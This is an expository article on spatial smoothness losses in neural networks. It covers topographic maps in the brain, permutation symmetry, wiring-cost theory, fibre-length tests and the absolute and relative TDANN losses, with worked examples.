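# Spatial Smoothness Losses and Topographic Organisation in Neural Networks

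## What a topographic map is, and why ordinary networks have none

A spatial smoothness loss is an extra penalty used in training an artificial neural network. Each unit, or artificial neuron, has a position on a two-dimensional sheet, and the penalty is low when nearby units respond similarly. During training, units with similar functions form clusters, so one patch of the sheet might respond mostly to faces and another mostly to places. An arrangement in which neighbouring units respond to similar things is called a topographic map.

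The idea comes from neuroscience. Neurons in many areas of the cortex, the folded sheet of tissue on the outside of the brain, form topographic maps. In *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, Margalit, Lee and colleagues count these maps among the most widespread findings in the field. It is not known why brains have them, but one leading proposal is that they keep the wiring between neurons short. Ordinary artificial networks have no such maps because of the arithmetic they use.

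### Three maps in the brain

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle. In primates, cats, ferrets and tree shrews, the preferred angle changes smoothly from one neuron to the next, and all the angles meet at scattered points called pinwheel centres. Rats and mice lack this large-scale map. Their neurons lie in a "salt-and-pepper" mixture, although close neighbours are still somewhat more alike than distant ones (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*). V1 also has a second, coarser map, called retinotopic, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field.

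Further along the visual pathway, neurons respond to whole categories of objects. Almost everyone has a face-preferring region on the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, and a place-preferring region near the parahippocampal gyrus, according to *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (Blauch, Plaut and colleagues, 2025). Readers also have a word-preferring region, which people who never learned to read lack, so experience must shape at least part of the map.

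The language system is less clearly organised. Nouns and verbs both engage the whole system, but verbs produce more activity in left frontal and posterior temporal areas, and nouns in left inferior temporal areas, according to earlier work summarised in *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* (Urbaniak, Paczyńska and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have not settled how sharp this division is or whether it concerns grammar at all. Nouns mostly name things and verbs mostly name actions, so a difference in meaning could produce the same pattern. *Neural Representation of Chinese Word Classes* (Luo, Deng and Sun, 2026) pooled 23 imaging publications on Chinese, a language with few grammatical endings, and found that the areas for the two word classes differed only partly.

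### Units, activations and correlated responses

A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The single number that comes out is the unit's activation. In symbols, the activation of unit *j* for an input **x** is

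$$h_j(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j),$$

where **w**<sub>j</sub> holds the unit's incoming weights, *b*<sub>j</sub> is its bias and σ is the nonlinear function. A layer is a set of units that work side by side, and a network is a stack of layers. In a fully connected layer every unit receives every number from the layer below. Hidden layers are those between the network's input and its final output. Training consists of showing the network many examples and nudging the weights, step by step, in whatever direction lowers the loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are.

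One activation reveals little about a unit, so we describe a unit by the row of activations it produces over many inputs. Two units are similar when their rows rise and fall together. The inputs may be pictures, sentences or video clips. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), each unit's row has one number for every two-second chunk of every video in the batch, the group of examples the network processes at one training step.

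The usual measure of likeness is Pearson's correlation:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{\mu} (h_i^{\mu} - \bar{h}_i)(h_j^{\mu} - \bar{h}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{\mu} (h_i^{\mu} - \bar{h}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{\mu} (h_j^{\mu} - \bar{h}_j)^2}}$$

Here μ runs over the inputs, and the bar marks a unit's average activation. The value lies between −1 and 1. An invented example with four units and four pictures shows how it behaves:

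| Unit | Face 1 | Face 2 | House 1 | House 2 | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Unit B responds about twice as strongly as A but correlates with it perfectly, because correlation doesn't depend on a unit's overall strength or resting level. C prefers houses exactly as much as A prefers faces. D follows some other property of the pictures, perhaps brightness, and its responses are uncorrelated with A's. These correlations hold only for these four pictures. A and B might be less correlated on a different set, so a map based on response correlations always depends on the inputs used to measure them.

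In visual cortex, two neurons are less correlated the farther apart they are along the surface. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019), an early paper on training with a spatial penalty, based its target on recordings of this pattern in macaque visual cortex.

### Why the order of hidden units carries no meaning

A diagram of a network shows each hidden layer as a neat column, with unit 17 directly above unit 18. That order is an accident of bookkeeping. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the output of a network with one hidden layer of *N* units as

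$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{a}_j\, \sigma(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j),$$

where **a**<sub>j</sub> holds the outgoing weights of unit *j*, those through which it affects the next layer. Each unit contributes one term to a sum, and a sum comes out the same in any order. If units 17 and 18 trade places and each takes its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights along, the network has a different list of parameters and computes exactly the same function.

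The matrix version gives the condition that makes this work. Write the network, leaving out biases, as *W*<sub>2</sub>σ(*W*<sub>1</sub>**x**), and let *P* be a matrix that shuffles a list of numbers. The function σ acts on each number separately, so shuffling before it or after it amounts to the same thing: σ(*P***z**) = *P*σ(**z**). Therefore

$$W_2 P^{-1}\,\sigma(P W_1 \mathbf{x}) = W_2 P^{-1} P\,\sigma(W_1 \mathbf{x}) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 \mathbf{x}).$$

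Reordering a layer's hidden units doesn't change the network's output if the outgoing weights are reordered to match the incoming ones. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls this a permutation symmetry and credits it to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen. Three hidden units have six equivalent orders, and 784 units have 784!, a number with more than 1,900 digits. The order that training produces depends on the random initial weights, so units 17 and 18 are no more likely to resemble each other than units 17 and 600.

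Shuffling a layer's units also doesn't change the measurements researchers most often use to compare networks with brains. One common tool is a table of how similar the layer's responses are for each pair of inputs. Each entry combines contributions from every unit, so the order of the units doesn't affect it, as Theiss and colleagues note. A network can therefore match the brain's responses closely and still have no layout to compare. This was true of language models when Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) added a spatial loss to one in *TopoLM*. On some brain recordings, the best models already predicted close to all of the variance that any model could explain, yet none had any counterpart to the arrangement of neurons on the cortex.

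Giving a network's units positions on a grid does not by itself produce a map, because the positions can be arbitrary. Sorting the units of a trained network can place similar ones together without changing the network's output, but it only rearranges responses the network has already learned. Those responses may differ in dozens of ways, while a flat sheet gives each unit only a few close neighbours, so there may be no order in which all neighbours match. For a network to develop a map during training, the positions have to affect how its weights are learned. The 2019 paper on face selectivity already stated that all of the model's parameters must be tuned under the spatial cost.

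### Two architectures and their free orderings

Most work on spatial losses concerns convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, and transformers, the design behind modern language models. One can shuffle the units in both, but with restrictions that affect how to lay them out on a sheet.

A filter in a convolutional layer is a small patch of weights, three pixels by three for example, which the layer slides over the image, computing the same weighted sum at every position. The grid of activations that one filter produces is a channel. A layer with 64 filters and 56 × 56 positions has 200,704 units but only 64 sets of weights, because all the units in a channel share one filter. Positions within a channel correspond to fixed places in the image. Rearranging the positions inside a filter changes what the network does, according to *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024). The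 channels, however, can be reordered freely, as *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) illustrates. A convolutional network thus has the retinotopic half of V1's organisation by construction, but nothing in its design puts a channel for vertical edges next to one for edges a few degrees off vertical.

Margalit and colleagues place individual units on the sheet, near others that respond to the same part of the image. *TopoNets* (2025) instead assigns a whole channel to each point on the sheet. Shared filters constrain Margalit and colleagues' approach, because changing one unit's weights changes those of every other unit in its channel. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023) therefore drops the sharing, so that units can learn different features in different parts of the visual field.

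A transformer for text first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each block of the network in turn takes this list, called the residual stream, as input and adds its result to it. The model that Rathi and colleagues trained has 784 numbers per token and twelve layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block.

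An attention block moves information between tokens. From each token's numbers it computes a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much of the second token's value flows to the first. In matrix form, with *Q*, *K* and *V* for the queries, keys and values of all tokens, the result is

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

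where *d* is the length of a key and the softmax function turns each token's row of matches into positive shares that add up to one. Most transformers run several attention "heads" in parallel and combine their outputs; this model has sixteen. A feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP, works on each token separately and is simply a pair of fully connected layers.

The shuffling argument applies directly to the hidden units inside a feed-forward block. In the residual stream, each block adds its output position by position, so the fifth number from one block is always added to the fifth number from every other. Shuffling the stream therefore leaves the network's output unchanged only if every block is rearranged in the same way. The numbers still have no natural order, but they keep the same order through the full depth of the network.

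### The combined loss

Turning such a network into a topographic one takes two additions. The first is a cortical sheet, which gives each unit of a layer a fixed place. Rathi and colleagues put their 784 numbers on a 28 × 28 grid. Margalit and colleagues base the size of each layer's sheet on estimates of the surface area of human visual cortex. The second is a new term in the loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \text{spatial weight} \times \text{spatial loss}$$

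The task loss is the ordinary training objective, such as the error in predicting the next token. The spatial loss is low when neighbouring units have similar responses or, in some methods, similar weights. Both groups compute it separately for each layer and add up the results. The spatial weight, usually written α, sets how strongly the spatial loss counts. It is 0.25 in the vision model and 2.5 in the language model, but these values are not directly comparable because the task losses differ. Setting α to zero removes the spatial loss and gives the non-topographic baseline that researchers compare topographic models against.

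The task loss depends on whether a layer's responses, taken together, contain what the next layers need, and layout has no effect on it. The spatial loss falls when neighbouring units respond alike, even if their responses are useless. Some smoothness should be possible without hurting the task, since any network has units with related functions that could sit together. Beyond that point the two losses compete. The next layer gets no more information from two perfectly correlated units than from one, so a sheet full of near-copies is very smooth but carries little information. Units also cannot change position during training, so gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, can only make neighbours more alike by changing what they compute. The vision model's median accuracy at recognising objects was 43.9%, against 48.5% for the same network without the spatial loss. Rathi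 and colleagues chose their value of α after an extensive search. Lower values did too little to bring out a map, and higher ones damaged both the model's predictions and the representations it learned.

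## The wiring-cost argument and its test in a trained network

The usual reason for accepting the lower accuracy that comes with a spatial loss is biological. Wiring uses a brain's resources, and a brain should need less of it if neurons with similar jobs sit close together. Neuroscientists have worked out this argument in detail for the visual cortex. The argument is about the length of connections, which a smoothness loss doesn't measure, so Margalit and colleagues separately tested whether their topographic vision model had shorter connections.

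### Why connected neurons should sit close together

Neurons send signals along axons and receive them on dendrites, thin branches that together make up the brain's wire. As Chklovskii and Koulakov (2004) point out in *Maps in the Brain*, wire takes up space and uses energy, and a long wire also delays and weakens the signal. All these costs grow with distance. Neurons that work together need connections to exchange signals. If two brains have the same connections and differ only in where the neurons sit, they compute the same thing, but the one with its connected neurons closer together uses less wire, so natural selection should favour it. The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed a version of this principle in the nineteenth century.

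In symbols, the best layout is the one that minimises

$$\text{wiring cost} = \sum_{i<j} C_{ij}\, d_{ij},$$

where *C*<sub>ij</sub> is the strength (or number) of the connections between neurons *i* and *j*, and *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between them. Take four neurons in a row, one unit of distance apart. Two are of type A and two of type B, and each connects only to the other neuron of its own type. In the order A, A, B, B both connections have length 1, so the total is 2. In the order A, B, A, B both have length 2, and the total is 4.

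Grouping wins here because unlike neurons have no connections at all. If every A also connects to every B with strength *s*, the four A–B distances add up to 8 in the grouped row and only 6 in the alternating one:

| Strength of A–B connections (*s*) | Cost of A, A, B, B | Cost of A, B, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 |

So grouping saves wire only if neurons connect more strongly to their own kind than to the other kind.

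Chklovskii and Koulakov use a thought experiment to argue that cortical maps must be related to wiring. If the neurons in a patch of cortex containing a map were moved to random positions with all their connections intact, each neuron would still receive the same signals from the same partners and respond as before, ignoring chemicals that drift between cells. The map would be gone and the wiring would be longer, but the computation would be the same. Reordering the hidden units of an artificial network also leaves its computation unchanged, but the network has no physical wires to lengthen.

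Wire, meaning axons and dendrites, fills much of the cortex, so even modest savings could matter. Koulakov and Chklovskii (2001), in *Orientation Preference Patterns in Mammalian Visual Cortex*, cite an estimate that it takes up about 60% of the volume. Chklovskii and Stevens (1999), in *Wiring Optimization in the Brain*, calculated the share of wire that would give each neuron the most synapses, the contact points between neurons, and also arrived at about 60%. Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002), in *Wiring optimization in cortical circuits*, reached the same figure by assuming that evolution kept wires short and signals fast and strong while packing in as many synapses as possible.

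If the cortex is already at this optimum, a layout that needs more wire must reduce its computing power. Chklovskii and Koulakov describe how a small excess can grow. A wire that takes a detour is longer, so it must also be thicker to deliver its signal on time. The thicker wire then gets in the way of others, which must take detours too. By this reasoning, even 10% too much wire could be a serious handicap.

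### The maps that short wires predict

Early visual processing mostly combines signals from neighbouring points of the image, so the neurons for those points need connections to one another. A retinotopic map keeps these connections short. In cats and rats, fibres from neighbouring retinal cells scatter in the optic nerve and return to order only at their destination, according to experiments that Chklovskii and Koulakov review, so the cortex doesn't simply inherit this order from the eye.

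V1 neurons also differ in which eye drives them more strongly, and in macaques the left-eye and right-eye neurons form alternating stripes or patches called ocular dominance columns. In a simplified model by the same two researchers, each neuron has eight connections. If four go to same-eye neurons and four to other-eye neurons, a salt-and-pepper mixture needs the least wire. If five go to same-eye neurons and three to other-eye neurons, stripes need less wire than the mixture, and if one eye also has clearly fewer neurons than the other, its neurons should form patches. In the full theory, stripes change to patches where one eye's share of the neurons drops below 40%, which is about where the macaque pattern changes.

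Koulakov and Chklovskii extended the calculation to preferred edge angles. They described a neuron's wiring by a connection function, the number of connections it makes to neurons whose preferred angle differs from its own by θ:

$$c(\theta) = [c(0^\circ) - c(90^\circ)]\, e^{-\theta^2/2a^2} + c(90^\circ),$$

rounded to a whole number. The first term is a bump of extra connections to neurons with similar angles, and *a* sets its width. The second is a constant number of connections to neurons of every angle. They then had a computer arrange thousands of neurons of 15 preferred angles on a grid so that the total wire was as short as possible.

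The shape of the connection function *c* determined the map. With only the constant term, the best layout was salt and pepper. A wide bump gave smooth parallel bands without pinwheels, and a bump about 35 degrees wide gave a regular lattice of pinwheels. Pinwheels can shorten the wiring because neurons around the point where all angles meet can reach every angle over a short distance, while most of the sheet stays smooth. For some connection functions, pinwheels and other breaks in the map saved more than 30% of the wire compared with the best smooth bands. Earlier models had suggested that pinwheels were faults left over from development.

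Researchers have applied the same reasoning at other scales. *Connectivity optimization and the positioning of cortical areas* (2003) compares many possible arrangements of whole cortical areas and finds that the real one needs the smallest volume of connecting axons. Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006) applied the reasoning to the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* (Zhang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) cites as an example of low wiring cost.

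### Rodents, columns and other objections

Individual V1 neurons in rats and mice prefer particular orientations, much as a cat's do, but neurons with different preferences are intermixed in a "salt-and-pepper" arrangement instead of forming a map. This is a difficulty for the wiring-cost argument, because if maps save so much wire, rodents should have them too.

Koulakov and Chklovskii answer that the rodent layout also minimises wiring, but for a different circuit. A salt-and-pepper mixture needs the least wiring when neurons connect equally to others whatever angle those prefer, so they predicted that rats have such connections. *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* reviews evidence that rodent cortex contains small subnetworks, in which strongly interconnected neurons also draw their input from the same subgroup of cells in another layer. If the members of a subnetwork also prefer similar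 angles, the prediction is wrong. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* describes faint local clustering in rodents, which would fit neurons connecting slightly more often to others that prefer similar angles.

This reply also exposes a weakness in the theory. It can explain a smooth map, a pinwheel map or no map at all by assuming a different connection function for each, so observing a map does not test it. A test requires measuring the connections independently and checking whether they predict the layout. Measurements in animals with pinwheels do show a central peak 20 to 40 degrees wide, the range in which the model produces pinwheels.

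Another objection is that the clusters may have no function. In 2005 the neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams concluded that "the column may have no function", as *The life of the cortical column* recounts. A column is a vertical group of neurons with similar responses. They based their conclusion partly on differences between species. Tree shrews have no ocular dominance columns, and in squirrel monkeys the columns vary between individuals and even within one animal, according to *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system*. The boundaries of columns are also doubtful. Responses can change abruptly about every half millimetre, yet stained tissue shows no dividing line there, according to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*.

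The wiring argument survives much of this, because it does not depend on maps having a role in computation beyond saving wire. The variation among squirrel monkeys is harder to explain, since the argument implies that the monkeys' connections should vary along with their columns.

*Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* attributes a rival explanation to Purves and colleagues, that columns are a by-product of the rules by which synapses form. Chklovskii and Koulakov don't regard developmental rules as a real alternative. Starting from the wiring cost, they derived a learning rule of the kind that modellers already used to grow ocular dominance columns, in which nearby neurons support each other and more distant ones compete. A map that grows by such a rule may therefore still save wire, though this would not show that the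 rule evolved for that reason.

Chklovskii and Koulakov do not claim to prove that the brain's wiring is optimal. They treat wiring cost as one constraint among several, and chance and ancestry also shape animals. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006) were among those who concluded that neural networks do not minimise wire length alone.

### From short wires to similar neighbours

A smoothness loss measures the similarity of neighbouring units instead of the length of wires. This approach predates deep learning. In 1990 Durbin and Mitchison modelled cortical maps with an "elastic net", which penalised placing neurons with uncorrelated activity next to each other. According to Chklovskii and Koulakov, Durbin and Mitchison chose correlation because it was convenient to compute. Unlike wiring cost, the penalty stopped growing beyond a certain distance.

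For similar neighbours to mean short wires, several things have to be true:

1. Neurons with similar responses must have more connections with each other than with the rest. Otherwise the cheapest layout is a mixture, as in the row of As and Bs.
2. A connection must go together with a positive correlation. Inhibitory synapses, or negative weights in a network, can push the responses of connected units apart. Two neurons can also respond alike because they share an input, with no connection between them.
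3. The cost of wire must rise with distance in roughly the way that the penalty assumes. Even for real wire the right formula is uncertain. *Exact Solution for the Optimal Neuronal Layout Problem* argues that the cost may grow with the square of the length, which would make the alternating row four times as expensive as the grouped one (8 against 2) instead of twice.
4. It must be possible to make neighbours similar without damaging what the network computes.

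The two situations differ greatly on the last condition. In the biological argument, the connections are fixed and the neurons move, so a better layout doesn't reduce performance. A smoothness loss leaves the units in place and changes their responses, which can reduce accuracy.

Feed-forward networks pose a further problem for the wiring-cost argument, because signals pass only from one layer to the next and units within a layer have no connections with each other. The biological papers mostly count wire within a cortical area, where most cortical wire is. The model of Margalit and colleagues has no such wire, so placing similar units together can only shorten the connections between layers. This could plausibly happen if neighbouring units need the same signals from the layer below, since a single bundle of fibres could then supply all of them. Truong and Hasson, in *Beyond topography*,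 note that correlations between nearby neurons in the brain also often come from shared input.

### Virtual fibres in a vision model

Margalit and colleagues tested for such a saving by estimating the fibre needed to link the units that respond most strongly to the same picture in two neighbouring layers. They did this for an early pair, layers four and five, which they compare with V1, and for a late pair, layers eight and nine, which they compare with the category-selective cortex on the underside of the brain. The late layers each have 25,088 units on a sheet 70 mm wide.

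For each natural image the procedure ran as follows:

1. Select the most active units in both layers, the top 5% in the early pair and the top 1% in the late pair. In the late pair that makes about 250 units per layer.
2. In the lower layer, group the active units with *k*-means, an algorithm that divides points into *k* clusters and finds the centre of each. A virtual fibre starts at every centre. Keep adding fibres until the active units are close enough to one, with a limit on the average distance of 10 mm in the late pair and 0.9 mm in the early pair.
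3. In the upper layer, divide the active units into the same number of clusters. The fibres end at the centres of these.
4. Match starting points to end points by linear assignment, a method that finds the pairing with the shortest total length. Add up the lengths of the fibres.

Measuring the length of a fibre from one sheet to the other requires knowing where the two sheets lie relative to each other, which the model doesn't specify. The researchers assumed that both sheets lie in one plane and touch along one edge, so the upper layer's sheet could be to the left or right of the other, above it or below it. With no reason to prefer one of these positions, they measured all four and reported the average. In the early layers they used many small, randomly chosen neighbourhoods instead of whole sheets to keep the computation manageable.

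In both pairs, total fibre length fell as the spatial weight rose, but so did accuracy at recognising objects. Margalit and colleagues conclude that low to intermediate spatial weights best balance fibre length against accuracy. This range includes 0.25, the value at which the model's maps most resembled those of the visual cortex. The main model learned without labels, by matching two altered versions of the same picture. At a weight of 0.25, it also needed less fibre than a variant trained to name labelled object categories and another trained with an earlier version of the spatial loss.

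Identifying a "best balance" between accuracy and fibre length requires knowing how much accuracy a millimetre of fibre is worth, and nobody knows this for this model. The experiment supports only the claim that a moderate spatial weight reduces fibre length with a limited loss of accuracy.

The placement of the sheets creates a more serious difficulty. In the late pair, matching points on neighbouring sheets are already 70 mm apart. If a patch in the upper layer lies 10 mm to the right of the spot that matches its partner below, the fibre between them is 80 mm long when the upper sheet is on the right, 60 mm when it is on the left, and just under 71 mm in each of the other two positions. The average is about 70.4 mm, almost the same as for a perfectly aligned pair. Averaging over the four placements removes most of the difference between good and bad alignment, and the total fibre length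 comes close to 70 mm times the number of fibres.

The number of fibres depends only on how tightly the active units cluster in the lower layer. By a rough calculation, 250 active units spread evenly over the sheet would need seven or eight fibres to meet the 10 mm limit, while 250 units in one compact patch would need one. A loss that makes neighbours respond alike gathers the most active units into patches, so in the late layers the shorter fibres largely reflect the clustering that the loss produces. Clustered activity could still let a brain use fewer bundles, but the shorter fibres are weak evidence that corresponding patches in different layers lie where short connections could link them. Placing one sheet directly over the other would have been a much better test of this.

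The measurement also leaves out the network's weights, linking units that are active at the same time whether or not one influences the other. The actual connections of a convolutional network don't change with the spatial weight, because each unit receives input from every channel at nearby image positions, however its neighbours respond. The total also excludes the wire from each active unit to the nearest fibre and the thickness of a fibre that serves many units. In another experiment, Margalit and colleagues artificially activated a face-preferring patch in one layer and found that activity in the next layer was concentrated in a face-preferring patch. That result depends on the learned weights and suggests that the fibres link patches that influence each other, but it gives no information about the fibres' length.

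Margalit and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including the lack of connections within layers and the use of a separate square sheet for each area. They explain that shared filters kept them from penalising wire directly, so they trained for smoothness and measured fibre afterwards. They raise the possibility that a developing cortex similarly follows a local rule that makes neighbours alike, which in turn keeps long-distance wiring short.

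### Penalising the wires themselves

Other researchers have put wire length into the training objective. In 1992 Jacobs and Jordan trained small, fully connected networks with a penalty on each weight that grew with the distance it spanned. In its simplest form such an objective is

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\, |w_{ij}|,$$

where *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the weight between units *i* and *j*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A long connection must then improve performance more than a short one to be worth keeping. Neighbouring units in these networks came to respond alike, as Truong and Hasson report, although the penalty contained no term for similarity. When the networks learned both what an object was and where it was, units for the two tasks ended up in different places.

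This result has not always held in larger networks. Modellers trained an image network on faces, objects and scenes with a penalty on weight times squared distance. It formed almost no map until they also restricted the signs of its connections, for example by allowing only positive weights between layers. With negative weights, a unit can use the same nearby inputs as its neighbour and respond in the opposite way, so short wires do not produce similar neighbours. This is the failure described in the second condition above. With the restrictions, a stronger penalty shortened the connections up to a point and barely affected accuracy.

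Zhang and colleagues used the direct penalty in recurrent networks, whose units connect to one another within a layer. They placed 131 units at random points around a circle and allowed fewer than 10% of the possible connections. The penalty was the sum of each connection's distance times its strength. During training, the network regularly dropped some connections and grew new ones, which were more likely to be short. The tasks included reading handwritten digits and recognising hand gestures and human activities.

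A mild penalty improved accuracy in networks trained to recognise activities. Accuracy rose as the researchers increased the strength of the penalty from 10<sup>−5</sup>, then levelled off, and fell once the penalty became too strong. The gain was larger than that from standard penalties on large weights, which ignore distance, so the location of the connections seems to matter as well as their size. The units also formed tightly connected groups, and this grouping was strongest near the best accuracy. Removing one group impaired the recognition of some activities far more than others.

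These results look more favourable than the steady trade-off in the vision model, but the two studies differ greatly. The recurrent networks are small and sparse, and the penalty acts on their actual connections, whereas the vision model is much larger and its penalty acts on responses. Zhang and colleagues also grouped units by their connections rather than by the similarity of their responses, so their grouping result does not show whether shorter wires produce the kind of map that a smoothness loss does. They also compared their networks with the nervous systems of *C. elegans* and the sea squirt *Ciona intestinalis*. Networks trained with the wiring penalty could match the distribution of connection lengths in both animals, and matched it best when they also performed well.

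In *Wiring Minimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Obeid searched for the layouts that minimise total wire length. Purely feed-forward networks usually gave a single map of the visual field, and sometimes none. With enough connections between units of the same layer, several maps appeared, in some cases as alternating mirror images like those of neighbouring visual areas in the brain. This suggests that connections within a layer affect which layout needs the least wire. The vision model of Margalit and colleagues has no such connections.

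Wire length can matter for artificial networks when engineers build them into specialised circuits. *Learning wire length efficient neural networks* compares three ways of shortening the connections. The best results generally came from applying a distance-based penalty during training and then removing small weights. Rearranging the units afterwards made little difference to networks trained with the penalty.

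## Matching response correlation to distance

The vision model of Margalit and colleagues and the language model of Rathi and colleagues are both topographic deep artificial neural networks (TDANNs). For each pair of units, their spatial loss compares the correlation between the units' responses to the distance between the units, and it is low when correlation falls with distance.

The loss has an older absolute version and a newer relative one. On a small sheet, the absolute version can be low only if almost all units respond similarly.

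### One training step

Positions on the sheet are in millimetres. At each training step the computer does the following:

1. It runs a batch of inputs through the network and records the activations. Margalit and colleagues use 512 images per batch.
2. It picks a neighbourhood, a small patch of the sheet, and takes the *n* units inside it.
3. For each pair of these units, it computes Pearson's correlation over the batch. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and their correlations form a list, **r**.
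4. For each pair, it turns the distance *d* into an inverse distance, *D* = 1/(*d* + 1). These numbers form a second list, **D**, in the same order.
5. It compares the two lists and reduces them to one number, the spatial loss of that layer.
6. It adds the weighted spatial losses of all layers to the task loss and back-propagates the total. Back-propagation works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss.

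The 1 in the formula for *D* keeps the result finite when two units share a position. *D* is 1 at zero distance, 0.5 at 1 mm and 0.1 at 9 mm. Because the units never move, **D** stays the same throughout training and only **r** changes.

A batch is a small sample of inputs, so **r** is noisy. Over 512 images, the correlation between two unrelated units will typically be about 0.04 away from zero by chance.

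### The absolute and relative versions

Hyodong Lee and James DiCarlo presented the first form of the penalty at a conference in 2018, in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*. They fitted a curve to recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects. The curve gave a target correlation for each distance, and the loss penalised pairs of units whose correlation differed from the target. They applied the penalty to one fully connected layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, with the layer's units at random positions.

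Jozwik, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Are Topographic Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Better Models*, extended the penalty to two fully connected layers on sheets of 10 × 10 mm. Lee, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Topographic deep artificial neural networks reproduce the hallmarks*, reported that a network of this kind developed clusters of face-preferring units. Its loss used the inverse distance itself as the target. Margalit and colleagues later named this the absolute spatial loss and wrote it as

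$$L_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} |r_k - D_k|,$$

where *k* runs over the *M* pairs. It is the average gap between a pair's correlation and its inverse distance.

Their own model uses the relative spatial loss:

$$L_{\text{rel}} = 1 - \text{Corr}(\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{D}).$$

Corr is again Pearson's correlation, but taken across pairs of units instead of across inputs. The loss is 0 when **r** rises in a perfect straight line with **D**, about 1 when the two are unrelated, and 2 when **r** falls in a perfect straight line as **D** rises, so that the most distant pairs are the most alike. Rathi and colleagues multiply the loss by ½ so that it runs from 0 to 1, and *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* does the same for its 2026 model. The same spatial weight counts half as much in these models.

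A row of three units, 1 mm apart, shows how the versions differ. Suppose that units 1 and 2 correlate at 0.8, units 2 and 3 at 0.6, and units 1 and 3 at 0.1. The inverse distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.33. To get the relative loss, subtract the mean from each list:

- correlations: 0.3, 0.1, −0.4
- inverse distances: 0.056, 0.056, −0.111

The products of matching entries add up to 0.0667. The square roots of the sums of squares are 0.510 for the first list and 0.136 for the second, and their product is 0.0694. Dividing 0.0667 by 0.0694 gives a correlation of 0.96, so the relative loss is 0.04. The absolute loss is the average of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.23, which is 0.21.

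| Arrangement | Relative loss | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the order 1, 2, 3, spaced 1 mm apart | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Unit 3 moved to the middle | 1.72 | 0.32 |
| Original order, all correlations halved | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Original order, spacing reduced to 0.01 mm | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Original order, spacing increased to 10 mm | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Moving unit 3 to the middle puts the most similar pair, units 1 and 2, at opposite ends. The relative loss rises almost to its maximum, while the absolute loss rises by only half. In the other rows, the order is correct and only the scale changes. This doesn't affect the relative loss, because Pearson's correlation subtracts each list's mean and divides by its spread, which cancels the effect of adding the same number to all the response correlations or multiplying them all by the same positive number.

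The two losses also push the weights in different directions. For the relative loss, the slope with respect to one pair's correlation is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{rel}}}{\partial r_k} = \frac{\rho\,\tilde{r}_k - \tilde{D}_k}{\lVert \mathbf{r} - \bar{r} \rVert},$$

where ρ is Corr(**r**, **D**), the tilde marks a list after subtracting its mean and dividing by its length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the denominator is that length for the correlations. In the original row, the slopes are 0.31 for units 1 and 2, −0.43 for units 2 and 3, and 0.12 for units 1 and 3. Training moves against the slope, so it weakens the first correlation and strengthens the second, since these two pairs are equally far apart and should be equally alike. It also slightly weakens the third. The loss would reach zero at correlations of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1.

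The absolute loss lowers the first two correlations, which are above their targets of 0.5, and raises the third, which is below its target of 0.33. So it makes the responses of units 1 and 3 more alike, although these units are the farthest apart.

The relative loss also has a weakness, since correlations of 0.07, 0.07 and 0.01 would bring it to zero, and neighbours that weakly related hardly form a map. Noise probably limits this problem in practice. Differences of a few hundredths are about as large as the chance errors in a batch of 512 images, so a network can reliably keep the loss low only if the differences between its correlations are larger than those errors.

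### Comparing only units in the same neighbourhood

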